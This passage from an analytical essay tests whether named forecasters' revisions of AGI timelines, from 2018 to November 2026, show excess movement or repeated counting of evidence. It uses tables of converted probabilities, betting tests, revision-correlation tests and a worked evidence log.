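| Kokotajlo, 2018: by 2040 | 30% | 14% | 1.6 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2020: by 2040 | 40% | 31% | 1.6 |
| Lifland, 2021: by 2036 | over 10% | 12% | 0.75 or more |
| Lifland, 2021: by 2100 | about 67% | 81% | 1.6 |
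| Lifland, July 2022: by 2036 | about 20% | 19% | 0.8 |

The spread of 0.8 fits Lifland's chances for 2036, which matter most here because 2030 is also in the early part of his curve. It fits Kokotajlo's first two forecasts badly, probably because his medians of 2070 and 2050 are guesses made from the same percentages that the conversion then fails to reproduce.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) provides a later check. It charts their August 2026 forecasts for an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of this by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, which implies a spread of about 0.85 on both sides of his median. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070.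 His spread is about 1.1 on the early side and 2.0 on the late side (own calculations), so a single spread of 0.8 understates the uncertainty in his recent forecasts.

### Kokotajlo's record

Each row of the table gives the movement and excess movement of the step that ends there (own calculations).

| Forecast | Median | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Movement | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
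| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | 3.7% | | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | 10.0% | 0.004 | +0.058 |
| November 2020 | 2030 (point of no return) | 52.5% | 0.181 | +0.340 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 58.6% | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | 59.1% | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 76.2% | 0.029 | −0.031 |
| November 2023 | 2027 | 80.0% | 0.001 | −0.020 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 80.9% | 0.000 | −0.006 |
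| February 2024 | 2027 | 81.2% | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 86.6% | 0.003 | −0.034 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 75.5% | 0.012 | +0.082 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 76.5% | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | 60.1% | 0.027 | +0.087 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 55.1% | 0.003 | +0.010 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 50.5% | 0.002 | +0.005 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | 68.9% | 0.034 | −0.002 |
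| Whole record | | | 0.300 | +0.478 |

The 2020 jump accounts for 0.34 of the 0.48 excess. His 2022 shift from 2029 to 2027 lowers the excess because it moved his probability further above 50%. The three moves he made to later dates in 2025 add about 0.18, although they produced less than a quarter as much movement as the 2020 jump. They add this much because they began at 87%, where a step back toward 50% has a large weight.

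Part of that 87% comes from the conversion. Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median in both December 2022 and January 2025, but his converted probability rose from 76% to 87%. This happened because a log-normal curve with a fixed spread narrows as its median gets closer, which leaves less chance of AGI arriving after 2030. If Kokotajlo became less sure of his date as it approached, as some forecasters do, his actual probability never reached 87%, and the 2025 reversal added less excess movement than the table shows.

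Three of the dates refer to events other than AGI as the group now defines it: the point of no return (November 2020), the automation of 99% of remote jobs (November 2023) and the "intelligence explosion" (April 2025). Leaving out the last two changes the excess by less than 0.01. Leaving out the point of no return raises it to 0.53, because his probability then goes directly from 10% in early 2020 to 59% in August 2021. The different definition therefore can't account for the jump, although it may have made the jump appear several months early.

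Kokotajlo's excess would also be higher if a tester relied on press coverage. The AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others had compared the year the group had earlier considered most likely with its new medians. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing the scenario. That median had moved later by publication, but nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. A tester who recorded 2027 instead of 2028 for April 2025 would find an excess of 0.29 for the move to December 2030, twice the 0.14 that Kokotajlo's actual medians give (own calculation).

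### Lifland's record

| Forecast | Median | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Movement | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 3.9% | | |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 6.7% | 0.001 | +0.026 |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 18.0% | 0.013 | +0.098 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 25.5% | 0.006 | +0.048 |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 39.1% | 0.018 | +0.066 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 45.8% | 0.005 | +0.015 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 31.8% | 0.019 | −0.012 |
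| November 2025 | 2035 | 21.6% | 0.010 | −0.037 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 23.0% | 0.000 | +0.008 |
| April 2026 | mid-2033 | 29.9% | 0.005 | +0.037 |
| Whole record | | | 0.077 | +0.249 |

Lifland's forecast moved far less than Kokotajlo's, and more than two-thirds of Lifland's excess comes from the rise in his uncertainty, from 0.037 to 0.209. His probability started near zero and rose toward 50% in five steps. Both men lowered their probabilities in 2025 in response to much the same developments, but this reduced Lifland's excess and raised Kokotajlo's, because Lifland was below 50% and Kokotajlo above it. The same change of mind can therefore look like overreaction in one man's record and underreaction in the other's.

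Most of Lifland's medians have been later than 2030, so the end of 2035 might be a better deadline for his forecasts. Using that deadline raises his total excess only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27 (own calculation).

### Comparing the records with the cutoffs and the bets

Kokotajlo's initial uncertainty was 0.036, so the simple ceiling on his total movement at the 5% level is 0.036 ÷ 0.05 = 0.72. Lifland's is 0.75. Both moved less than their ceilings, Kokotajlo by 0.30 and Lifland by 0.08. The fixed-stake bets also fall short of the threshold of 20. With a stake of 4, a tester would have turned $1 into $3.60 on Kokotajlo's record and $2.40 on Lifland's. With a stake of 8, the figures are $6.80 and $4.50.

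These results depend on the spread in different ways. The next table repeats the calculation for both records up to April 2026 (own calculations).

| Forecaster | Spread | First probability | Movement | Excess movement | 5% cutoff for movement | Winnings, stake 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 6.1 |
| Kokotajlo | 0.8 | 3.7% | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 6.8 |
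| Kokotajlo | 1.2 | 11.7% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Lifland | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 3.7 |
| Lifland | 0.8 | 3.9% | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Lifland | 1.2 | 12.0% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

With a spread of 0.5, both men exceed the cutoff, Kokotajlo by a factor of more than ten and Lifland by a factor of more than two. They do so because their first probabilities are very low. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 0.2% chance is almost certain it won't happen, so she would exceed the cutoff if she later took the possibility seriously. But a spread of 0.5 contradicts what the two men said. It would have put Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by 2040 at about 4% in 2018, when he said 30%, and Lifland's chance of it by 2036 at about 3% in 2021, when he said more than 10%.

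The verdict on Kokotajlo is still fragile. Treated as a bet, the simple ceiling gave a score of 14 on his record in April 2026, and the score would have passed 20 with any spread below about 0.74. On Lifland's record, the score would have passed 20 only with a spread below about 0.65.

A simpler bet earns even more against Kokotajlo. Suppose a tester had paid 3.7 cents in 2018, the price that the conversion gives, for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. In January 2025 the ticket would have been worth 87 cents, 23 times as much. A rational forecaster's probability has at most a one-in-23 chance of rising that much, so the result is significant at the 5% level, provided the tester chose the ticket in advance.

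But the 3.7% comes from the guessed median of 2070, so the result is weak evidence about Kokotajlo. The forecasts can be matched to the 30% and 40% he actually stated for 2040 in two ways. The first keeps the spread at 0.8 and moves the medians to about 2052 and 2045, which puts his probability of AGI by 2030 at 11% in 2018 and 15% in early 2020. The second keeps the medians and widens the spread to about 1.6, which gives 19% and 26%. The ticket then rises at most about eightfold and four-and-a-half-fold, respectively. The excess of his whole record falls from 0.48 to 0.37 with the first method and 0.25 with the second, and the bet with a stake of 8 pays $4.90 and $3.40 (own calculations).

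If the test starts instead in August 2021, with the first AGI median in the list that is not a guess, he begins at 59%. From then to April 2026, his movement is 0.11 and his excess is 0.08, and the tester's dollar grows to $1.30 with a stake of 8. Nearly everything that looks unusual about his record happened before August 2021, in the part that is based on two inferred medians and a forecast of a different event.

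### The forecasts since August 2026

Two later updates need separate treatment because the question changed. From August 2026 the group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not made this clear before and that some members had already assumed it. A probability with that condition is normally higher than one without it, so some of the rise since April may reflect the new wording. Neither man published a probability for a slowdown, so a tester can't work out the unconditional probabilities.

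In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland described their timelines as slightly shorter. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder milestone from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland moved his from mid-2030 to January 2030. What they published is consistent with AGI medians of early 2029 for Kokotajlo and the start of 2033 for Lifland, which convert to probabilities of 74% and 32%.

The large change came on 10 November. METR had examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model had put the probability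 of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, and each gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Using 50%, the middle of that range, for both men gives a 95% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The ends of the range give 89% and 98%. The table adds these steps to the earlier records (own calculations).

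| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 69% | 30% |
| August 2026 | 74% | 32% |
| November 2026 | 95% | 95% |
| Movement since 2018 or 2021 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Excess movement | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Winnings, stake 8 | 1.2 | 13 |

Kokotajlo's record now looks ordinary. His November step took him further from 50%, which lowered his excess and cost a tester with a stake of 8 most of the winnings. Lifland's step of 63 points had the opposite effect. It added more movement than all his updates in the previous five years and raised the tester's winnings from $4.80 to about $13. That is still short of 20, although a ticket bought at his 2021 probability of 3.9% would now be worth 24 times its price.

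Lifland's step from 32% to 95% implies a likelihood ratio of 37, meaning that the evidence must be 37 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. That is a lot for three months of news, but the figure is sensitive to assumptions. With a spread of 1.1, closer to what he published for automated coding, and a 35% chance of AGI before 2028, the ratio is about 6 (own calculations). One strong and unexpected report could reasonably supply that much evidence.

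Kokotajlo may have updated too slowly before November, or too far in November. The newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) argues that many such updates correct an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. It also raises the concern that some people are now going too far. Kokotajlo's four forecasts from January to November 2026 all moved in the same direction (51, 69, 74 and 95%), with a combined excess of −0.12. Sluggish updating produces this pattern, but so does rational updating on a run of surprising news.

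### Where repeated counting could have entered

Kokotajlo's 2020 jump is his largest step and the hardest to interpret. Going from 10% to 52.5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10. He could have seen one result that strong, or seen a result with a ratio of about 3.2 and counted it twice. If he actually started at 26%, a single result with a ratio of 3.2 would be enough. The group's list includes no reasons for the change, so it doesn't favor repeated counting over ordinary surprise.

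His 2022 move to 2027 required a ratio of only about 2.2. Someone who joins an AI company may see unpublished results, which would be new evidence, but may also hear many colleagues draw the same conclusion from the same results, which mostly would not be new evidence. Above 50%, repeated counting and justified updates in the same direction both lower measured excess, as this step did.

The reversal of 2025 is a better candidate for repeated counting. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later in February, in August and again over the winter, cutting his odds of AGI by 2030 by factors of about 2, 2 and 1.5. His stated reasons all concern progress that was slower than he had expected. If all three updates had rested on one observation, his probability should have stopped falling at about 75% instead of reaching 51% (own calculation). But new evidence did arrive during 2025. GPT-5 came out in August,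 and each further month without a very large jump was a little more evidence against the fastest timelines. The reasons overlap, but the dates alone don't show by how much.

Greenblatt's post shows why a forecaster can rationally move a forecast later even when progress is speeding up. METR's measure of task length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024. He still moved his expectations later because he had given real weight to much faster progress.

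Lifland's own account contains the clearest possible cases of repeated counting. In December 2024 he moved his forecast earlier by three years, partly because of early results from the group's timelines model. In April 2025 he moved it earlier by another year, based on two versions of the same model. If those versions mostly repeated the early results, he counted part of that evidence twice. The April update added only 0.005 of movement and 0.015 of excess, too little for any test to detect. His mid-2024 update, made after he spent time with people who expected AGI sooner, may be another case, since people who work closely together tend to have read the same things.

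When the group corrected its model in July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast back by two years. In the earlier worked example, a forecaster who caught her own mistake showed a positive excess because she moved from 90% back toward 50%. Lifland was at 46% and moved away from 50%, so his correction made his excess slightly smaller.

The reasoning behind the 2026 forecasts raises the same problem. In August the group made three separate estimates of when the automated coder would arrive, based on METR's task lengths, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. The dates were close together, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be, because all three extrapolate the same recent improvement in AI models. The group also acknowledged that its members might have chosen their inputs with a bias toward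 their existing views, and Kokotajlo set one input partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt.

Most of the simple extrapolations in the November update also rely on data about Anthropic, including its employees' estimates of their own speed-up. METR's report was only partly new information. According to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A forecaster who had already updated on that figure should have updated again only as much as METR's independent check justified. Kokotajlo and Lifland had published nothing between August and November, so they could properly update on both at once.

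*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) takes the criticism further. It points out that many of the best-known charts of imminent superintelligence, including the original *AI 2027*, use METR's idea of task length and often its data. It argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. If it is right, treating each of these charts as separate support for short timelines means counting METR's results several times.

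Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. In 2023 and 2024 most people who published more than one AGI forecast moved their dates earlier. In 2025 several moved them later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, while the writer Benjamin Todd was a rare exception. Those who updated between January and April 2026 all moved earlier again. These forecasters define AGI and state their uncertainty too differently for their forecasts to be combined in one calculation. The shared timing suggests that Kokotajlo and Lifland were responding to public developments rather than to private quirks, but it fits equally well with forecasters reading the same few reports and one another's work.

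Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against actual progress over the previous 18 months. He found that he, superforecasters and AI experts had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. By that standard, the later dates forecast in 2025 were a move in the wrong direction, but they could still have been the right response to what was known that year.

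### Probabilities of catastrophe

The same test could be run on probabilities of an AI catastrophe, without conversion if the forecaster stated them directly. It would need several dated figures from one person for the same event. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an undated Turkish newspaper article, quotes Kokotajlo as giving about a 70% chance that the present course ends in disasters such as human extinction. That is a single figure, as is Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

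If Kokotajlo publishes further figures, a tester would start from his 70%, which has an uncertainty of 0.21. The simple ceiling would reject his forecasts only after a total movement of 4.2, and the lower cutoff that uses the variance only after about 2.5. His excess movement would fall if his next figure were above 70% and rise if it were below (own calculation).

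## Telling repeated counting apart from other explanations

Most records with excess movement, like Kokotajlo's jump in 2020, fit several explanations. To tell these apart, a tester usually has to question the forecaster, and some questions only work if asked before the news arrives.

### Other causes of excess movement

A forecaster can judge every report correctly and still show excess movement because her starting probability was too extreme. If she starts at p when she should have started at r, her expected excess by resolution is (r − p) × (1 − 2p) if the answer arrives all at once, and a third of that if it arrives in many tiny steps (own derivation). Starting at 5% instead of 10% gives +0.045 in the first case and +0.015 in the second. Starting at 10% instead of 5% gives −0.040 and −0.013. Augenblick and Rabin explain why the sign varies. Someone who updates correctly from the wrong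 start drifts toward the right probability, and the expected excess is positive if that drift is toward 50% and negative if it is away from 50%.

Starting with too low a probability looks much like repeated counting, because both produce a run of rises. A forecaster who starts at 5% instead of 10% has odds that are too low by a factor of 2.1, and they stay too low by that factor however much she reads afterward. Repeated counting adds a new error each time old news returns. If two forecasters follow the same news and judge it alike, the ratio between their odds should therefore stay constant. If the ratio grows whenever a familiar story comes back, one of them is probably counting it again.

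A rational forecaster may also have met a run of real surprises. Here the tester can use a limit that follows from Bayes' rule:

probability after the news ≤ probability before it ÷ the chance she gave the news.

If a forecaster's estimate is 20% and she thinks some news is 80% likely, she can't consistently go above 25% when it arrives. Carlsmith uses this limit to argue against people who dismiss AI risk. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, which he has since called too generous. Someone who starts at that figure and thinks GPT-6 will probably be very impressive can't consistently go above 0.00004% if it is.

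Before a model's release, a tester can ask a forecaster how likely she thinks various results are and what probability she would hold after each. If she later moves past the limit her answers set, she has reacted to more than the news. The method fails when the news doesn't match any of the results she described, which happens often. Her advance answer may also be worse than her later one. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he points out that a person with a phobia of flying expects to think a crash far more likely once on board, and shouldn't adopt that number today.

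Base-rate neglect makes a forecaster move too much and leaves her too unsure, whereas repeated counting leaves her too sure. Suppose she starts at 50% and receives three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. A rational forecaster reaches 96%. A forecaster with α = 0.5, who keeps only the square root of her earlier odds at each update, reaches 87%, and an uninformative fourth report then takes her down to 72% (own arithmetic). The tester can tell the two errors apart by looking at what happens to her forecast when there is little news. A forecaster who forgets old evidence slides back toward 50%, while one who recounts it moves further away.

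Augenblick and Rabin draw a similar distinction by comparing biased people with a rational person who sees the same signals. In the long run, the beliefs of someone with base-rate neglect move more than the rational person's and become less certain. The beliefs of someone who overreacts to signals also move more but become more certain, as do those of someone who counts one report on three separate dates. An outsider can rarely make this comparison because it requires knowing how a rational person would have updated.

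Overreaction to one vivid event is the hardest explanation to separate from repeated counting. A forecaster who treats a likelihood ratio of 3 as 9 leaves the same record as one who reads two reports of the same result in an afternoon and applies a ratio of 3 for each. The tester has to ask the forecaster what likelihood ratio she assigned to the event by itself. If she answers 9, she overreacted, but if she answers 3, and another 3 for the second report, she counted the result twice.

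Sometimes the two errors occur together. Carlsmith describes opening a paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a simulated town, and feeling more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet he would already have thought it very likely that he would see such a thing one day, and a friend had predicted it to him months earlier. If "very likely" meant 95%, the paper should have raised any of his probabilities by a factor of at most about 1.05. He had already taken the information into account when he agreed with his friend, and seeing the paper inclined him to count it again.

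Noise differs from repeated counting in the direction of the next change. A number that is too high by accident will probably be followed by a lower one, while a forecaster who counts the same news again moves further in the same direction. If she notices her mistake and reverses it, the reversal looks like noise, but she should be able to name the reports she counted twice, which someone who merely stated a number carelessly could not do.

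### Steady movement in one direction

Many people see a long run of changes to a forecast in one direction as irrational in itself. In AI forecasting, the best-known complaint comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In May 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could hold a conversation and play video games, and forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates for a weak form of AGI sharply earlier. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) collects Yudkowsky's remarks about such updates. Yudkowsky called their direction "excruciatingly predictable", said he had not updated on the latest news himself, and wondered whether Metaculus's forecast of what its own forecast would be in three years would be saner.

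Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had no scored forecasts to compare with those he was mocking. Yudkowsky had said only that his own behavior seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. In the comments, Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky had not claimed a better track record and was right about Gato. Kokotajlo argued that Metaculus should have moved earlier because Gato combined components that researchers had already published.

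If Kokotajlo was right, people who changed their forecasts because of Gato were either late or counting familiar results again. But David Johnston, who was forecasting on that question, gave a different reason for moving from 2034 to 2026. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build one system for both language tasks and games, and Gato showed him that someone had tried. He also said that he defers somewhat to the other forecasters on the site, which would introduce some repeated counting, since they were reacting to Gato too.

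Yudkowsky is wrong that steady movement alone shows bad updating, because the direction of a rational change is often predictable. He may be right that forecasters expect their future probabilities to be higher on average than their present ones, which would be a fault. His suggestion of forecasting the forecast would test for this on a yes-or-no question, but not for a median date, which can drift even when the updating is rational.

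Having been ahead of the crowd also proves little. Suppose the correct probability is 80% on each of ten questions, and the crowd starts there while one person says 95% on all of them. Eight of the events happen, and on those eight the crowd gradually moves up to 95%. That person's average squared error is 0.183, against 0.160 for the crowd's initial forecasts (own arithmetic).

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar puzzle about a Metaculus question whose forecast fell almost every day. He reasoned that if a share price fell for twenty days in a row, somebody would bet on a further fall and end the streak. He wondered whether the site was averaging old forecasts with new ones. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* checked about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next. The post attributes this to noise, which is worst on questions with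 few forecasts. On the questions with the most forecasts, the correlation between one day's change and the next was slightly positive, perhaps 0.1, and it vanished over two days.

Carlsmith's more general rule is that people should usually expect to move toward what they already believe, because they expect the evidence to support it. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become less worried, so a steady rise in worry is a warning sign. The rule also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is less than a 1% chance that she will ever fall to 99%. Carlsmith recalls someone at a 2018 discussion who accepted empirical arguments for being more worried but only theoretical arguments for being less worried, and he rejects that asymmetry.

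The rule has exceptions, such as the riverboat passenger who fears a waterfall. In another example that Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, a person plans a car trip for 3 p.m., with a 10% chance that it falls through. Her probability of a car accident that day rises as 3 p.m. approaches and the trip stays on, then falls as she drives and has less road left. The rise is at most a ninth of the starting probability, and a much larger one would be a warning sign even in this case.

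### Deadlines and open questions

A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* illustrates how forecasts with a deadline drift downward. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and the question is whether a zero will come up within ten days. The chance starts at 65%. If no zero appears, it falls to 61%, 57% and 52%, and continues through 27%, 19% and 10% to 0%. Each of these probabilities is correct, and there is a 35% chance that the forecast only falls.

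That falling record has movement of 0.046 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.227, so its excess is −0.18. A tester might conclude that the forecaster updated too slowly. If the only zero comes up on the tenth roll instead, the excess is +0.62 (own calculations). Over every possible run of rolls, the excess averages zero.

For a question that is still open, however, nobody sees every possible run. All the records that exist today for "AGI by the end of 2030" come from a world where AGI has not yet arrived, like the die before its first zero. The passing of time alone therefore biases the test, in a direction that depends on the forecaster's current probability. Suppose she thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in each of the next five years if it hasn't arrived already. If she starts at 40%, a year without AGI should take her to 33.5%, which adds −0.013 to her excess. If she starts at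 80%, it should take her to 72%, which adds +0.046 even though her update is correct (own calculations).

A tester can remove this effect if he knows how her probability is spread over the years. Write p for her probability that AGI comes by the deadline and F for the chance she gave, on the same date, to its coming before her next forecast. If it doesn't come, her old forecast implies a new one of

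(p − F) ÷ (1 − F).

He then measures the step from this implied number and calculates its excess as (1 − 2 × implied) × (new − implied). Given that AGI has not arrived, this excess has an expected value of zero for a rational forecaster (own derivation). An unchanged forecast can hide an update. The forecaster who stays at 40% for a year should have dropped to 33.5%, so she has in effect updated on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

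For Kokotajlo the correction is small. His January 2025 forecast, once converted, gave an 87% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. That implied about 85% a year later if AGI had not arrived by then. A year passing without AGI therefore explains about 2 of the 36 points by which his probability fell that year (own calculation).

### How often a forecaster should move

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa notes that a probability moving one point at a time takes 2,500 steps on average to get from 50% to 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is nearly five changes a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice because some events carry far more information than others, and guesses that an ideal market price would move by a point in about half of all weeks.

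Another contributor, Lawrence, replied that the result depends heavily on how the news arrives. Suppose a forecaster spreads a 50% chance of doom evenly over ten years and expects no warning signs. Her probability changes by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and the expected number of weeks with a change above one point is 0.5. A forecaster who instead moves ten points at a time needs only 25 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. Other critics said that nothing justifies treating beliefs as a random walk with equal steps. Kwa and Lawrence then agreed that some reasonable models, but not all, give a one-point change in most weeks, and that Lawrence's model without warnings almost never describes a sufficiently smart forecaster.

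Small changes add little to the movement total, even when they are frequent. One point a week adds about 0.005 of movement a year, or 0.05 over ten years, which is a fifth of what a forecaster at 50% should expect before resolution. Larger changes add movement much faster. One commenter noticed their probability of doom moving five points every one to three weeks, calculated that they should expect about ten such moves a year, and concluded that they were updating too much. At one move a fortnight, they would reach the expected total of 0.25 in less than four years (own arithmetic).

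A reply partly defended such frequent changes by listing the stages in which news about a single model arrives: benchmark results, then the public release, then tools that make the model more capable, then research on whether weaker models can supervise it, and a year later an open model of similar ability. Each item adds some new information, but the items overlap a great deal. A forecaster who updates on each as if she had heard nothing about the model before will make the frequent changes that Kwa describes, but she will be counting the same information repeatedly.

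### Testing whether revisions continue or reverse

Economists have a standard test for the kind of momentum that worried Alexander. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls forecasts weakly efficient if their revisions and errors are uncorrelated with past revisions. In its simplest form, the tester fits

next change = ρ × last change + error

to a series of forecasts of the same event. For a rational forecaster ρ is zero. A positive ρ means that changes tend to continue, which is momentum, and a negative ρ means that they tend to reverse. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, applied the same idea to about 1,200 adjustments made between 1978 and 1982.

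Absorbing news too slowly and counting it again when it returns would both make successive changes in a forecast positively correlated. The first is the natural interpretation of Nordhaus's result. For a short record, the tester can multiply each change by the next and add up the products. A rational forecaster should expect the total to be zero. The table compares this sum with excess movement (own calculations).

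| Record | How it arose | Sum of products | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 75, 90, 96.4% | One report counted on three dates | +0.047 | −0.126 |
| 10, 25, 50, 75% | The same error from a low start | +0.100 | +0.245 |
| 50, 90, 75% | Two reports counted together, then a correction | −0.060 | +0.120 |
| 45, 55, 45, 55% | Careless reports of an unchanged 50% | −0.020 | +0.030 |
| 65%, falling daily to 0 | The die that never shows a zero | +0.040 | −0.181 |

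When a report resurfaces and the forecaster counts it again, it moves her forecast in the same direction as before, so the product of the two changes is positive whatever her forecast was. The revision test therefore shows momentum in both of the first two records. The movement test shows a deficit when her forecast moves away from 50% and an excess when it moves toward 50%, so the revision test is better for detecting repeated counting of evidence that resurfaces late.

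The test can't identify the cause, though. Suppose a forecaster receives a single result with a likelihood ratio of 27 but triples her odds on three occasions instead of updating all at once. Her record is 50, 75, 90, 96.4%, the same as if she had counted a result with a ratio of 3 three times. She updated slowly but reached the right probability, while the repeated counter overshot. The die example produces a similar pattern without any error, so a tester should correct for the deadline first.

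The revision test needs only dated forecasts, but it needs a lot of them. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, pooled forecasts of different events to get more power when each event had only a few. If other news comes between a report and its return, the momentum shows up two or three revisions later, and a test that compares only neighboring changes will miss most of it. But looking further back can reduce the test's power. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of people with confirmation bias, which resembles spaced repeated counting, the movement test caught everyone over 100 questions, while the revision test caught 87% using one earlier change, 51% using two and 4% using five.

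Ordinary correlation tests also assume that all changes are about equally variable, but probabilities move little once they are near 0% or 100%. When Augenblick and Rabin ran the ordinary one-step test on simulated rational forecasters, it wrongly rejected rationality 67% of the time, and two common multi-step versions did so every time. A version that allows for unequal variability removes most of these false rejections.

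Results for crowds are also weak evidence about one person, because a consensus can fail an efficiency test even when every member uses their own limited information correctly, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) explains. The slight momentum on Metaculus's largest questions could arise this way.

### A log of evidence

The published numbers aren't enough to tell a forecaster who absorbs strong evidence slowly from one who counts weak evidence repeatedly, because the two differ only in how strong the evidence was. To check directly, she can log the strength of each item as it arrives, as a likelihood ratio given everything already in the log, and multiply her odds by that ratio (own construction).

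Suppose a laboratory announces a result, and an outside evaluator then publishes a favorable report based largely on the laboratory's data. The forecaster considers how likely the announcement and the report would each be if AGI arrives by her deadline and if it doesn't (own example).

| | If AGI arrives by the deadline | If it does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory announces the result | 60% | 20% | 3 |
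| The evaluator reports, given an announcement | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| The evaluator reports, given no announcement | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| The evaluator reports, overall | 37.2% | 12.4% | 3 |
| Both happen | 36% | 10% | 3.6 |

The announcement or the evaluator's report alone would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Once the announcement was out, the report was fairly likely whether or not AGI is coming, so its ratio is only 1.2. Together they multiply her odds by 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, which raises her probability from 10% to 29%. If she uses 3 for both, she multiplies her odds by 9 and reaches 50%.

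Her log might look like this. It includes a line for a year without AGI, on the same assumption of an equal chance in each of five years.

| Entry | Rests on | Ratio by itself | Ratio given earlier entries | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 10% |
| Laboratory's announcement | Laboratory's data | 3 | 3 | 25% |
| Evaluator's report | Mostly the same data | 3 | 1.2 | 29% |
| Newspaper story about both | Both of the above | 3 | 1 | 29% |
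| A year passes without AGI | The calendar | 0.77 | 0.77 | 24% |

Someone who used the third column for all three reports would have reached 75% before the end of the year. If the laboratory later withdraws its result, the forecaster can also use the log to see how much of her update to reverse.

The order of the entries shouldn't change the product of her ratios, so she can check the ratios by working them out again in a different order. If she had read the evaluator's report first, its ratio would be 3, and the announcement's would then be 1.2, because an evaluator seldom publishes a report without an announcement. If her own ratios multiply to 3.6 in one order and 6 in the other, she has not yet worked out how the announcement and the report are related.

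Entries that share a source shouldn't always be discounted. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 1% chance if it isn't. Two groups are each certain to announce the breakthrough if it is real, and each has an independent 10% chance of announcing it by mistake if it isn't. One announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.74, since it is probably a mistake. Both together have a ratio of 5.5, more than 1.74 × 1.74 = 3.0, because two independent mistakes are unlikely (own calculation). A forecaster who discounted the second announcement as a repeat of the first would update too little.

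Keeping the log is a lot of work. The forecaster has to judge how probable each report would have been in two imagined worlds, given everything else she has read, and she has to do this for dull news as well as striking news. If she logs only what alarms her, each ratio can be right and the total can still be too high. Small errors also accumulate. Overstating each of twenty ratios by 10% makes her odds 6.7 times too high, enough to move her from 10% to 43% (own arithmetic). She may also pick ratios to justify a probability she already had in mind, so she should write each one down before she calculates her new probability.

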